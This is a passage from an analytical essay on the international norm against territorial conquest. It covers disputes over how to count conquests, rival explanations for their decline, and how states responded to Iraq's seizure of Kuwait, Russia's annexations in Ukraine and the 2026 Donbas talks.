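Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* extends the list to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, 24 more than in the article. At about one attempt a year, the six extra years would explain only some of the increase, so Altman has probably also added or recoded older cases. The total grew by a sixth in one revision, which shows how much judgement goes into these counts, though the book lists every attempt in an appendix so that critics can dispute particular cases. The book keeps the article's main finding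 that large conquests have waned and small seizures have persisted. It gives more space to explaining the small seizures, which Altman attributes largely to image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers.

### Four conquests or thirty-five?

The edition of the Correlates of War list that Altman examined contains four conquests since 1975. For the same years, he finds 35 initial attempts, a count that excludes later advances and counter-attacks in the same conflict. The older list suggests that conquest had nearly disappeared, happening about once a decade, while Altman's shows attempts in most years. Both lists can be accurate because they use different criteria.

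Failed attempts are the most obvious difference. The older list records changes of territory, so an invasion that the victim repels may not appear in it. Somalia's war for the Ogaden and Argentina's landing on the Falkland Islands both failed in this way. Pezeshk considered this the most important omission in the older data. He added that if states kept fighting for land and merely failed to get it, Hathaway and Shapiro may have no decline in wars of conquest to explain. Failed attempts cannot account for the whole gap, however. If about half of the 35 attempts succeeded, as half of all partial attempts did, some seventeen gains remain, about four times the older count.

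Hathaway and Shapiro looked for land acquired during military conflict, but a fait accompli works best without fighting. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, a shoal in the South China Sea that both countries claim. China has held it ever since. Because nobody died, a researcher who starts from a list of wars or battles will probably never come across the case.

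To be listed, a transfer also needs a clear previous owner and a clear new one. Land that was already in dispute has no agreed previous owner, and some occupiers never declare themselves the new one. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states rather than annexing them, although Russian troops are stationed in both and neither could do much that Russia opposed. Schultz observes that later conquests are more likely to be ambiguous in these ways. If so, a list limited to clear transfers will miss more cases in recent decades than in the nineteenth century, and so exaggerate the decline.

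The last choice is whether to count small or unpopulated territories. The Economist excluded small islands and unpopulated areas from Altman's data and reported that violent bids for territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none. Altman includes those places and concludes from the same data that seizures of small and thinly populated territories have not declined.

Altman's recalculation of Zacher's percentage involves similar judgements. Zacher found that about 30 per cent of territorial wars since 1945 had moved borders, and Altman puts the share at 59 per cent. On Altman's figure, the drop from the earlier level of nearly 80 per cent is about twenty percentage points rather than about fifty. The percentage depends on which wars count as territorial and on how large a change counts as a redistribution. The Korean War, for example, ended in 1953 with a front line close to the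 old dividing line but not on it. A strict coder would count this as a redistribution, and a more relaxed one would not. Because there have been only a few dozen territorial wars since 1945, a handful of such decisions can shift the result by ten points or more.

Which list is better depends on the question. The list without the reefs is better for judging how likely people are to come under foreign rule, and it shows that this has become far less likely. Attempts are better evidence than gains of whether rival states share a commitment against expansion, since even a failed attempt shows what a government was willing to do. Seizing an empty reef from another state violates Article 2(4) just as seizing a province does. But a government that takes only empty places, and takes care not to start a war over them, is still showing restraint, though it is unclear how much of that restraint comes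 from the rule and how much from fear of war.

### What everyone accepts

The two sides agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Zacher's article is about coercive border changes, and Altman does not deny that large ones became rare. Paul Hensel, Michael Allison and Ahmed Khanani are more sympathetic to the territorial integrity norm than Altman is. In *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, an early version of an article they published in 2009, they likewise found that successful seizures had become much less frequent while many attempts continued. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) start from the same contrast and ask why governments still fight over small pieces of land when almost none now try to conquer whole states.

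The attempts at conquest that continue come from a minority of the world's borders. Schultz estimates that in 2025, 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6 per cent had settled one more recently. In 7 per cent, a claim remained open but had not led to any military confrontation for two decades. The remaining 24 pairs, also about 7 per cent, had an active dispute that had turned military within that time. New disputes are also very rare between neighbours that have gone two decades without one. Most governments are therefore not currently tempted to take a neighbour's land, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they were.

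### Russia's invasion in the series

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was already an outlier. The Economist, using Correlates of War data, found no large conquest between the late 1970s and that year. Crimea had more than two million inhabitants, at least twenty times the total The Economist counted in all the other lasting conquests of the preceding four decades. Hathaway and Shapiro called the seizure the exception that proves the rule, and noted that before 1928 states conquered the equivalent of about eleven Crimeas a year.

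Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was much larger and targeted defended territory, including the capital, Kyiv. After the attack on Kyiv failed, the Russian government announced on 30 September that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions that it did not wholly control. In October 2022 Russian forces held some 15 per cent of Ukraine, or about 35,000 square miles. On Hathaway and Shapiro's figures, that is about six times the area that states conquered in an average post-war year, but less than a third of the area they took in an average year between 1816 and 1928. Adding all of it would raise their post-war total by roughly a tenth. One war of this size does not return conquest to its nineteenth-century level, although the earlier clusters of conquest also began with single wars.

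It is harder to say whether Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a fifth attempt to conquer a whole state. Vladimir Putin has said that Russians and Ukrainians are "practically one single people", and the march on Kyiv suggests that he wanted control of the entire country. But Russia has claimed only Crimea and four other regions as its territory. An obedient government in Kyiv would have suited Russia without further annexation, and installing one would not have counted as conquering the whole country. Because Russia was unable to carry out its plan, a coder who must choose a single label has to guess what the plan was.

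The war also departs from the pattern of limited seizures with few casualties. OPB's *Russia thought it would take days to seize Ukraine* (2026) reports estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of up to 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian dead by December 2025. The institute believes that no major power has suffered such losses in any war since 1945. Russian forces took only 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, according to an Institute for the Study of War estimate quoted in the newsletter *#WTH* early in 2026. If Russia keeps what it holds, every dataset will show the largest conquest since the 1970s. If Ukraine recovers the land taken since 2022, a list of only lasting territorial changes may omit the invasion.

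## Did the rule cause the decline?

Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb twenty days later. In the same decade, the United States became stronger than any rival, world trade began a long expansion, and people in Europe and East Asia had fresh memories of a war that had killed tens of millions. Any of these might explain why governments have almost stopped trying to absorb whole countries. Because they came so close together, researchers cannot identify the cause from the date of the decline alone and have to ask what else each cause would lead governments to do.

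### What a would-be conqueror weighs

Suppose that a government is thinking of seizing land from a neighbour, and that it attacks if

p × V − (1 − p) × L − S > 0

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of the land, L the loss if the attack fails, and S the penalty that other states impose for attacking at all, such as sanctions or a break with allies. The rule against conquest enters mainly through S. The numbers below are illustrative and on an arbitrary scale, and p is one half throughout.

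| Situation | V | L | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss, with a penalty | 10 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| Moderate loss, no penalty | 10 | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| Ruinous loss, with a penalty | 10 | 30 | 3 | −13 |
| Ruinous loss, no penalty | 10 | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Moderate loss, poorer land, no penalty | 6 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

When failure would mean a loss of 8, the penalty makes an otherwise profitable attack unprofitable, so the rule prevents it. When failure would mean a loss of 30, or when the land is worth only 6, the government holds back even without the rule. A historian who sees only that no invasion took place cannot tell these cases apart, so the post-war decline is consistent both with the rule having prevented invasions and with war having become too dangerous.

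The calculation also shows that the rule's effect may be limited. If the land is worth 10 and the odds are even, a government that fears no penalty attacks whenever it would lose less than 10 by failing. A penalty of 3 lowers that threshold to 4, so the rule changes the decision only when the possible loss is between 4 and 10.

In real cases, the terms affect one another. Outsiders who arm the victim lower p, and outsiders who refuse to recognise the conquest lower V, since few firms will invest where the title to land is in doubt. The formula also leaves out any government that thinks conquest is wrong and would not consider it however much it stood to gain.

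### The norm and the law

Zacher attributed the decline to a norm that emerged between 1919 and 1945, won acceptance over the next thirty years and then became part of regional institutions. He thought governments backed it more out of interest than conviction, and that the industrial countries' main fear was that a territorial dispute could start another major war. He thought economic trends had also helped, especially in later decades, and doubted that any single factor explained support for the norm, even within one group of countries.

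This makes the norm partly a product of the fear of war. If the same fear raised both L and S, governments would both show more respect for the norm and attempt fewer conquests, even if the norm had little effect.

*The Puzzle of Peace* (Goertz, Diehl and Balas, 2016) tries to make the norm more precise by dividing it into a norm against conquest, a norm against secession that makes an exception for decolonisation, and the doctrine of inherited borders. The division helps with awkward cases such as India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961, which most governments soon accepted because they saw it as the end of a colony.

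Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that before 1945 the states most likely to disappear were buffers, countries lying between two rivals, each of which had reason to seize the buffer before the other did. Rivals and buffers still exist, but violent state deaths have nearly ceased, which Fazal attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted. Such a norm should push strong states to control weak ones by other means. The Soviet Union replaced the governments of Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States replaced Iraq's in 2003, all without moving borders. Economic explanations also predict this pattern, however, because rich countries have little use for more land but still quarrel over policies and regimes.

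Hathaway and Shapiro put more weight on the law itself. They argue that the 1928 Pact directly restrained the states that had committed themselves to it, and that the rest faced consequences for breaking it. Much of their evidence comes from reversed conquests. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Germany and Japan would have lost their gains after total defeat under almost any legal system. Their better evidence is their finding that, since the Second World War, states that were attacked and then won on the battlefield have not tried to gain land beyond the old border, whereas such states did in the nineteenth century.

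Other data point the same way. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 5 per cent of peace accords before 1919 restored the pre-war boundaries after one side had captured territory, while more than 90 per cent did after 1970. Fear of war explains this poorly. When a state's army already holds the land, the chance of success is close to one and the possible loss barely counts, so the sum reduces to roughly the value of the land minus the penalty (V − S). A victor that withdraws must think the penalty is larger.

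The value of conquered land may be small, or even negative if the inhabitants resist. Land is also useful for bargaining. Israel gave Sinai back to Egypt under their 1979 treaty in return for peace with its strongest neighbour. But a nineteenth-century victor could usually get peace and keep a province too. This change in what winners can expect is among the strongest evidence that the rule had some effect of its own.

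### War as a way to settle disputes

O'Mahoney thinks most of this literature looks for the norm in the wrong place. Conquest is one of several practices that changed over the same period. Governments declared war in about 65 per cent of nineteenth-century wars, but in only 9 per cent of those since 1945. More than 70 per cent of wars between states before 1950 ended with a peace treaty, compared with 15 per cent of later ones. He attributes all these changes to states no longer accepting war as a legitimate way to settle disputes and acquire rights.

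He traces the consequences through three kinds of behaviour. First, governments reframe their actions, as Russia did when it called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and justified its annexations by referendums. Second, they turn to uses of force that look less like a war of conquest, such as seizing an empty island. Third, other states stay consistent with their principles by refusing to recognise conquests, much as a court refuses to treat a thief as an owner. A victor then gains little from a peace treaty that hands it territory, because no other state will help enforce the treaty.

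To show the difference, O'Mahoney compares two Japanese attacks on China. In 1895 Japan won a war and gained Taiwan, other territory and a large indemnity by treaty. Russia, Germany and France made it give up one piece of the mainland, but only because that piece threatened their own plans, and Japan received extra silver in exchange. In 1932, after the American and League statements on non-recognition, Japan and China signed an armistice but no treaty transferring rights. The comparison supports his claim about treaties better than it supports a claim about conquest, since Japan kept Manchuria for another thirteen years.

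One strength of the theory is that it explains facts most of its rivals don't address, such as why governments stopped declaring war. Nuclear weapons and the price of land would not explain that change. Fazal offers a competing explanation, that governments avoid formal declarations to escape the laws of war. O'Mahoney replies that not declaring war has protected no one from liability, and cites the war-crimes charges that the International Criminal Court brought against Putin in 2023.

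The theory is also hard to refute, at least on conquest. If governments stop conquering, it can explain this as avoiding an illegitimate act, and if they go on seizing small places, it can explain this as displacing that act. O'Mahoney does make one riskier prediction, that the few remaining peace treaties will either deal with matters the two sides can enforce themselves or have outside backing. The treaties since 1945 fit this prediction. But he also accepts that a state that does not need others' cooperation can still profit from force, so illegitimacy should restrain a self-sufficient power least.

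### Fear of war and the bomb

Altman instead argues from the same record that governments became less willing to start wars, so they made fewer of the attempts at conquest that were likely to provoke one. He thinks a norm against aggression in general might have contributed, but sees little need for a separate norm about territory to explain the decline. John Mueller had already argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that developed countries came to see major war as absurd and repulsive, as they had earlier come to see duelling and slavery.

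If an aversion to war ended large conquests, wars over other things should have become rarer too. The evidence for that is mixed. No two great powers have fought each other directly since American and Chinese troops did so in Korea, but O'Mahoney summarises a statistical study by Bear Braumoeller (2019) that found no steady long-run fall in how often states start conflicts, and no decline in how deadly wars are. The United States has fought repeatedly since 1945 without annexing any country. The persistence of such wars suggests that governments object to annexation in particular, or have stopped wanting land.

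Nuclear weapons raise L to the ruinous level in the table. They explain well why neither superpower tried to take land from the other's allies in Europe, where the armies were large and the borders often in doubt. But they should protect only the states that have them and the allies those states will defend. Latin America and Africa have had very few successful conquests, even though most of their governments have never had a nuclear protector.

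Nuclear weapons have not always protected their owners' territory. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands although Britain had the bomb, and in 1999 Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. In both cases the attackers took a small piece of territory and expected that nobody would use nuclear weapons over it. The danger of total war makes limited attacks seem safer, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Western governments have armed Ukraine but kept their own troops out of the fighting, largely because Russia is a nuclear power, so Russia faces a smaller penalty than a weaker aggressor would. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, faced a coalition army in 1991.

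### Land that no longer pays

The economic explanation is that conquest has become less profitable. A medieval king who took a neighbour's fields took most of what made the neighbour rich. Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that countries such as Japan and West Germany had prospered through trade without controlling more land. Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), added that large firms now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror of an advanced economy would capture only parts of the production chain, and investors would leave. Occupation also needs many soldiers, whose labour becomes more expensive as a country develops.

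In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky, Graham and colleagues (2020) tested whether, over two centuries, states that depended more on income from land invested more in competing for territory. They found in 160 regression models that these states did, whether they were democracies or autocracies. The share of land-dependent states has fallen worldwide, which gives a plausible reason for the decline in large conquests, and the dependence that remains explains why some governments still want land. These results do not rule out a third factor, since states that modernised early also tended to join the institutions that condemn conquest.

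The timing is also hard to explain by economic change, which was gradual, while the absorption of whole states fell from a wave between 1935 and 1940 to near zero after 1945. Germany and Japan were already industrial when they set out to conquer, partly because trade barriers and the threat of blockade made them want their own food and raw materials. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies it occupied. So a ruthless conqueror could still profit in the 1940s, and the gains from conquest seem to depend on whether a country can buy what it needs abroad.

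The strongest objection is oil, which an occupier can pump with few workers and little local cooperation. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) point out that existing theories cannot explain why powerful countries leave such wealth alone. They look at the conqueror's own productivity. A more productive country can field a stronger army for the same effort, but it also gives up more at home by diverting people and capital to conquest. This could explain why the United States did not keep Kuwait's oilfields in 1991, but it does less to explain why poorer neighbours have so rarely tried to conquer small oil states.

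### Protectors, voters and old borders

Small rich states are a useful test of whether the rule prevents conquest because they are too weak to deter invaders themselves. Kuwait's army could not have stopped Iraq, which invaded in 1990. Iraq had also claimed Kuwait in 1961, just after Kuwait became independent, but British troops arrived within days and Iraq did not attack. Kuwait survived both times because other countries sent soldiers, but it is unclear whether those countries were defending the rule or their oil supplies.

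American power may also have contributed to the decline. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, observes that President Wilson found it easier to defend territorial integrity because the United States had by then finished expanding across the continent. After 1945 the United States could impose penalties that a league of smaller states could not. In 1956 and 1957 Eisenhower pressed three friendly countries, Britain, France and Israel, to give up the Egyptian territory they had taken. Schultz reports research by Carter and Abramson showing that states make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted.

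If enforcement came mainly from Washington, however, America's partners should have got away with more than its enemies, and they often did. The United States tolerated Israel's gains in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974, and did little about Indonesia's invasion of East Timor in 1975. But American power cannot be the whole explanation. Latin American states had settled most of their border conflicts by the 1930s, and none of those settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. Schultz also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst's point that African states did not need the United States to make them accept their inherited borders or to keep them doing so.

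Democracy also has too limited a reach to explain the whole decline. Zacher argued that liberal democracies came to see conquest as a cause of major war and a violation of self-determination. Voters may also gain little from an expansion whose profits go to a ruler's supporters. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, Hensel and Frederick (2017) used data from 1816 to 2001 and found no territorial claim between two democracies that ended through military action. But for most of that time, most pairs of states included at least one autocracy, and conquest became rare among those pairs too. The political scientist Douglas Gibler has argued that the causation partly runs the other way, because governments with secure borders need smaller armies and can more easily become democratic.

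Schultz emphasises the borders themselves. Once people know which police, courts and tax offices belong to which side, both states benefit from leaving the line where it is. Investors and traders come to rely on it, and governments set up bodies to manage disputes along it. Some of this stability exists because governments expelled millions of people after 1945, including about twelve million Germans, and so removed many of the minorities on whose behalf a neighbour might have invaded. Old borders may also be calm partly because the two neighbours never had much to fight over. The age of borders may explain why the decline in conquest lasted, but it cannot explain why conquest fell so sharply in the 1940s, when many borders in Europe were new.

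### Empty islands and ambitious officers

Governments still seize small, ungarrisoned places, and Altman treats this as evidence against the norm's influence. Uninhabited territories made up 28 per cent of conquest attempts before 1980 and 60 per cent afterwards, and the share of places without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 per cent. Suppose a reef is worth 2 in the formula, an attempt to seize it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and a failed attempt loses 1. Before any penalty, the seizure yields 1.8 − 0.1, or 1.7. If other states imposed the same penalty of 3 for every seizure, the result would be −1.3, and reefs would be the first places that governments left alone. But governments still take them, as one would expect if fear of war were the main restraint.

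O'Mahoney's answer, in these terms, is that the penalty varies. Outsiders react less to a seizure that hardly looks like war. If the disapproval for taking the reef is only 1, the result is +0.7, and the norm still deters larger attacks. In principle, the two accounts predict different behavior. Fear of war should steer governments away from garrisons above all, while concern for legitimacy should steer them away from inhabited places as well. In Altman's figures the two shares rose almost together, so they do not distinguish between the accounts.

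The economic explanation is weaker here, since a government has little to gain economically from seizing a barren rock. Altman and Lee found that the material and ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain which territorial disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that the people behind a seizure often want to be seen carrying it out. Military officers take small pieces of territory to win promotion or political office, especially in states where the armed forces have more political power. The Argentine generals who ordered the Falklands landing ran the government and badly needed popular support.

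An officer who decides to seize territory can claim the glory if he succeeds, while his country bears most of the losses if he fails and nearly all of any sanctions. Penalties aimed at the state will then deter him less than they should, and some violations are better explained by who makes the decision than by the weakness of the norm.

### Testing the rule with treaties

In a conference paper, Hensel and Frederick tried to measure the norm's strength directly by counting treaties with at least five members that bind each member to respect the others' territory. They studied the claims between 1816 and 2001 in which one government demanded territory held by another. One version of their count is the average number of these treaties per state worldwide in a given year, and another is the number that both parties to a dispute had joined. They also separated treaties that forbid taking land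 by force, such as the League Covenant, from those that contain a general promise to respect members' territorial integrity, such as the 1976 treaty among South-East Asian states.

| What happened as the worldwide average rose | Promises against forcible transfer | General promises |
|---|---|---|
| New territorial claims | more | fewer |
| Fatal clashes over existing claims | more | no clear effect |
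| Claims ended by military action | no clear effect | fewer |
| Claims settled by agreement | fewer | fewer |

The best evidence for the norm is that the odds of a territorial claim ending by military action in a given year were about two-thirds lower for each additional general treaty that both sides had joined. This estimate allows for the importance of the land, recent fighting, the balance of strength and the age of the claim. But fighting over existing claims did not become less common, and peaceful settlements became rarer as the worldwide norm grew stronger, perhaps because a holder that no longer fears losing the land by force has little reason to negotiate.

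The kind of promise closest to the rule against conquest did worst. Hensel and Frederick suggest that this may be because such treaties were most common when the norm was still young, in a period that included the run-up to the Second World War. The good results are also hard to interpret, because governments that don't want each other's land are more likely to sign a treaty promising to respect it, so the restraint may have existed before the treaty. The worldwide number of general treaties also grew after the 1960s along with trade and the number of nuclear-armed states, and the study controls for neither.

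An earlier article by Hensel, Allison and Khanani found that worldwide support for the norm was a better predictor of fewer violent conflicts than whether the two rivals had signed treaties upholding it. They took this as a sign that pressure from other states makes the norm effective, which would mean that it works through S. But worldwide support is also the measure whose effect is hardest to separate from those of other changes over the same decades.

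No single explanation covers the whole record. Fear of war and falling returns to land explain well why large conquests between advanced countries ended. They do not explain why some victors hand back captured provinces, or why governments try hard to avoid the appearance of conquest. The rule explains these better. As Schultz argues, it matters for the future which causes were most important. If governments lost interest in land because economies and weapons changed, the restraint should last until economies or weapons change again. If it depends on the norm, American leadership, open trade and democracy, the conditions that sustain it are already under strain.

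## What happens when a state breaks the rule, and is it holding now?

Whether the norm deters conquest depends on how other governments respond when a state takes land. No world police force will remove the occupier, so they must choose among three responses of their own. They can refuse to recognise the gain, which makes the land worth less to its holder. They can cut off trade and finance, which raises the economic cost of the attack. Or they can fight, which makes the conqueror less likely to keep anything. Since 1945 they have fully used all three against an annexation only once, after Iraq seized Kuwait.

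### Three responses and a veto

Non-recognition is the easiest response for outside states, so they use it most. In 1971, after South Africa had refused to leave Namibia, the International Court of Justice set out what non-recognition requires. The court said that other states must not make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, send consuls there, or do business that would strengthen South Africa's hold. They still had to accept South Africa's registers of births, deaths and marriages, so that the inhabitants would not suffer for the occupier's wrongdoing.

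Turkey invaded Northern Cyprus in 1974 and is the only country that recognises it as a state. Flights from abroad have to go through Turkey. In 1994 the European Union's court ruled that member states could not accept export certificates from the Turkish Cypriot authorities, and local fruit growers lost much of their British market. Decades of non-recognition have made the territory poorer, but Turkish troops are still there.

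Non-recognition can also keep a lost country's legal claim alive. The Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States never recognised the annexation, so Baltic diplomats kept their legations in Washington open for half a century. When the three countries broke free in 1991, most governments treated them as existing states regaining their independence, rather than as new states seceding from the Soviet Union. Soviet weakness freed them, though, and without it they might still be under Soviet rule.

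Economic penalties are strongest when the Security Council orders every UN member to impose them. Without an order, each government decides for itself, and a conqueror can sell to those that don't impose penalties, as Russia did when it shifted oil sales to India and China after 2022.

Under the UN Charter, governments were to commit troops to the Security Council in advance for collective force. None ever signed the necessary agreements, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead. It was able to do this for South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and could not veto the decision.

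Russia has attended ever since, and its veto has blocked the Council three times over Ukrainian territory: the day before Crimea's referendum in March 2014, the day after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and on 30 September 2022, when Putin proclaimed the annexation of four more regions. At a Council debate on the Charter in May 2026, summarised in the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*, a Georgian minister invoked the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. That rule does not cover enforcement, so Russia could still veto sanctions against itself. France's delegate said the Council shared responsibility for the weakening of international rules, and cited the growing use of vetoes. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter, but it can only make recommendations.

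### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it within two days. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, first claimed to be helping a Kuwaiti uprising and set up a provisional government. On 8 August he dropped the pretence and announced Kuwait's merger with Iraq.

The Security Council met within hours of the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. On 6 August it banned almost all trade with Iraq. On 9 August all fifteen members voted to treat the annexation as null and void, and called on every state not to recognise it. No other government recognised it. Iraq then ordered foreign embassies in Kuwait to close, on the grounds that the city was no longer a capital. Many governments kept their embassies open, even after Iraqi soldiers cut off the buildings' water and electricity, and the American and British ambassadors stayed until December.

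The embargo was very tight. Turkey and Saudi Arabia shut the pipelines that carried Iraq's oil, and from late August foreign warships stopped its shipping. In December CIA director William Webster told Congress that Iraq had lost about 97 per cent of its exports. But Iraqi troops stayed in Kuwait. Many American politicians wanted to give the embargo a year or more, but the Senate narrowly approved war, by 52 votes to 47, so nobody knows whether economic pressure would have been enough.

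On 29 November the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The United States had worked for this result. It agreed to receive China's foreign minister, whom it had kept at a distance since the killings around Tiananmen Square the year before, and it cut its aid to Yemen after the vote. A coalition of more than thirty countries began bombing on 17 January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in four days of ground fighting at the end of February.

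The Council then required Iraq to respect the border it had accepted in 1963, to pay compensation and to give up its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq formally accepted the border in November 1994. A UN fund took a share of Iraq's oil income and paid victims 52.4 billion dollars, finishing in 2022.

Several things made this response possible. Iraq had neither a veto nor nuclear weapons. Kuwait held a large share of the world's oil, and Iraqi troops stood close to the Saudi fields, which held far more. The Soviet Union, until then Iraq's main arms supplier, needed Western goodwill. And no government could plausibly call the invasion a border dispute, because Iraq had tried to abolish a UN member.

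Attackers who take only part of a country have much less to fear. Altman examined 63 such seizures since 1945 and found that outsiders fired on the attacker to defend the victim in five, about 8 per cent. The count leaves out attacks that never happened because a government expected outsiders to fight, as Iraq may have done in 1961 when British troops landed in Kuwait. It also leaves out weapons, loans and sanctions. Even so, a general planning to seize an island can reasonably expect to fight only the island's owner.

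### Crimea and the annexations of 2022

In late February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. After a referendum held under their guard, Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. Western governments froze the assets of officials and banned investment in Crimea. After separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down an airliner that summer, these governments also restricted lending to Russian banks and sales of oil technology. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the peninsula. But the next year German companies agreed to build a second gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic, and Putin could reasonably have concluded that the penalty was bearable.

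The response in 2022 was much stronger than in 2014. Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves and sent Ukraine weapons. Ukraine used them to recover about half of the newly occupied land by the end of the year. The UN General Assembly also condemned the 2022 annexations by a larger majority than it had the annexation of Crimea.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
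|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014: Crimea's referendum has no validity | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| March 2022: Russia must withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| October 2022: the four annexations have no validity | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2025: call for peace and Russian withdrawal | 93 | 18 | 65 |

Only Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia in October 2022. China and India abstained, but neither has recognised the annexations.

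In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a text that its European allies supported. Support fell from 143 votes to 93, but many of the governments that no longer voted in favour wanted negotiations by then and disliked a text that assigned blame, so the fall does not mean that fifty governments had come to accept Russia's gains. The American vote is the more important change, because the United States had organised the defence of Kuwait. In November 2025 an American draft peace plan went further and proposed recognising Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in practice though not in law (*de facto*).

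### The bargaining over Donbas

Russia claims all of Donbas, which consists of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Russian forces control nearly all of Luhansk, but Ukraine holds several large cities in Donetsk, including Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators discussed Donbas in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, their first meeting in that format since February, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. team crafts map shift so Putin can claim Donbas win* (2026). Russia again demanded the rest of Donetsk, as Zoria (2026) reported in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, and its delegation preferred to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire.

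American envoys have floated at least three ideas. One is to redraw the two regions' boundaries on Ukraine's own maps, The New Voice of Ukraine reports, citing The Economist. Putin could then announce that he controlled all of Donbas, while Ukraine kept its fortified cities. Another is to let Russian oil and gas back into European markets, which EU law now forbids. A senior Ukrainian official said his government would never agree to the new map while the war went on.

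Another idea was to give Ukraine NATO membership if it left Donbas. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said the Americans had raised this for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *US proposes Ukraine cede territory in exchange for joining NATO* (2026). Proto Thema's *Η Ουκρανία μπαίνει στο NATO, εάν παραχωρήσει το Ντονμπάς στη Ρωσία*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal, names Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, as the idea's sponsor. It describes an alternative in which both armies would stop at the present front line and the United States, perhaps with European allies, would guarantee Ukraine's security by treaty.

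Zelensky did not reject the NATO offer at once. He said he had no right to decide alone and would consult Ukrainians if Western governments confirmed specific guarantees. He also said, according to Vesti.bg's *Ще се откаже ли Украйна от Донбас, за да влезе в НАТО*, that Ukraine would not recognise the occupation in any case. By 24 November he was firmer. Vesti.bg's *Зеленски* reports that he told local officials that leaving Donbas voluntarily would mean losing the war, and that once a country had given up land, no guarantee could protect it from demands for more. In an October survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 61 per cent of respondents called withdrawal completely unacceptable, even in return for American and European guarantees.

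Withdrawing from land and ceding it have very different legal effects. If Ukraine pulled back its army but kept its claim, the land would be occupied territory, and other states would still have to withhold recognition. A treaty that transferred the land to Russia would conflict with the Vienna Convention. Oleksandr Khara, a former Ukrainian diplomat quoted by Vesti.bg, thinks that even a referendum would set a dangerous precedent, whatever the result, because it would put a border changed by force to a vote. But a government has to be able to end a war it cannot win. Finland ceded about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union in the 1940s and kept its independence, and few Finns today think their leaders should have fought on.

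The bargain also depends on whether anyone believes the guarantee. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil, but none of them promised to defend it. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kraiev expects the NATO offer to become another Budapest Memorandum, because he estimates that at least half of NATO's members have reservations about admitting Ukraine.

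Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Washington wanted a deal by early January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress, and that Kushner had admitted deadlock over territory. Trump denied that he had a deadline. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that American, Ukrainian and European officials met online on 4 December to agree on a common position, and that Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics". Nobody had set a date for the next round of talks. Russia holds the territory it conquered but has obtained almost no recognition of its claims, and Ukraine's allies are discussing how much of the conquest to tolerate.

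### Greenland

The American government, which was mediating in Ukraine, had itself threatened to take land from an ally. Trump had said for more than a year that the United States needed Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. In January 2026, the month in which American forces removed Venezuela's president, he threatened to use military force and announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, according to Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*. He also suggested he might withdraw the United States from NATO over the dispute, according to Sutherland's *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (2026). The usual reading of Article 2(4) covers only the threat to use force.

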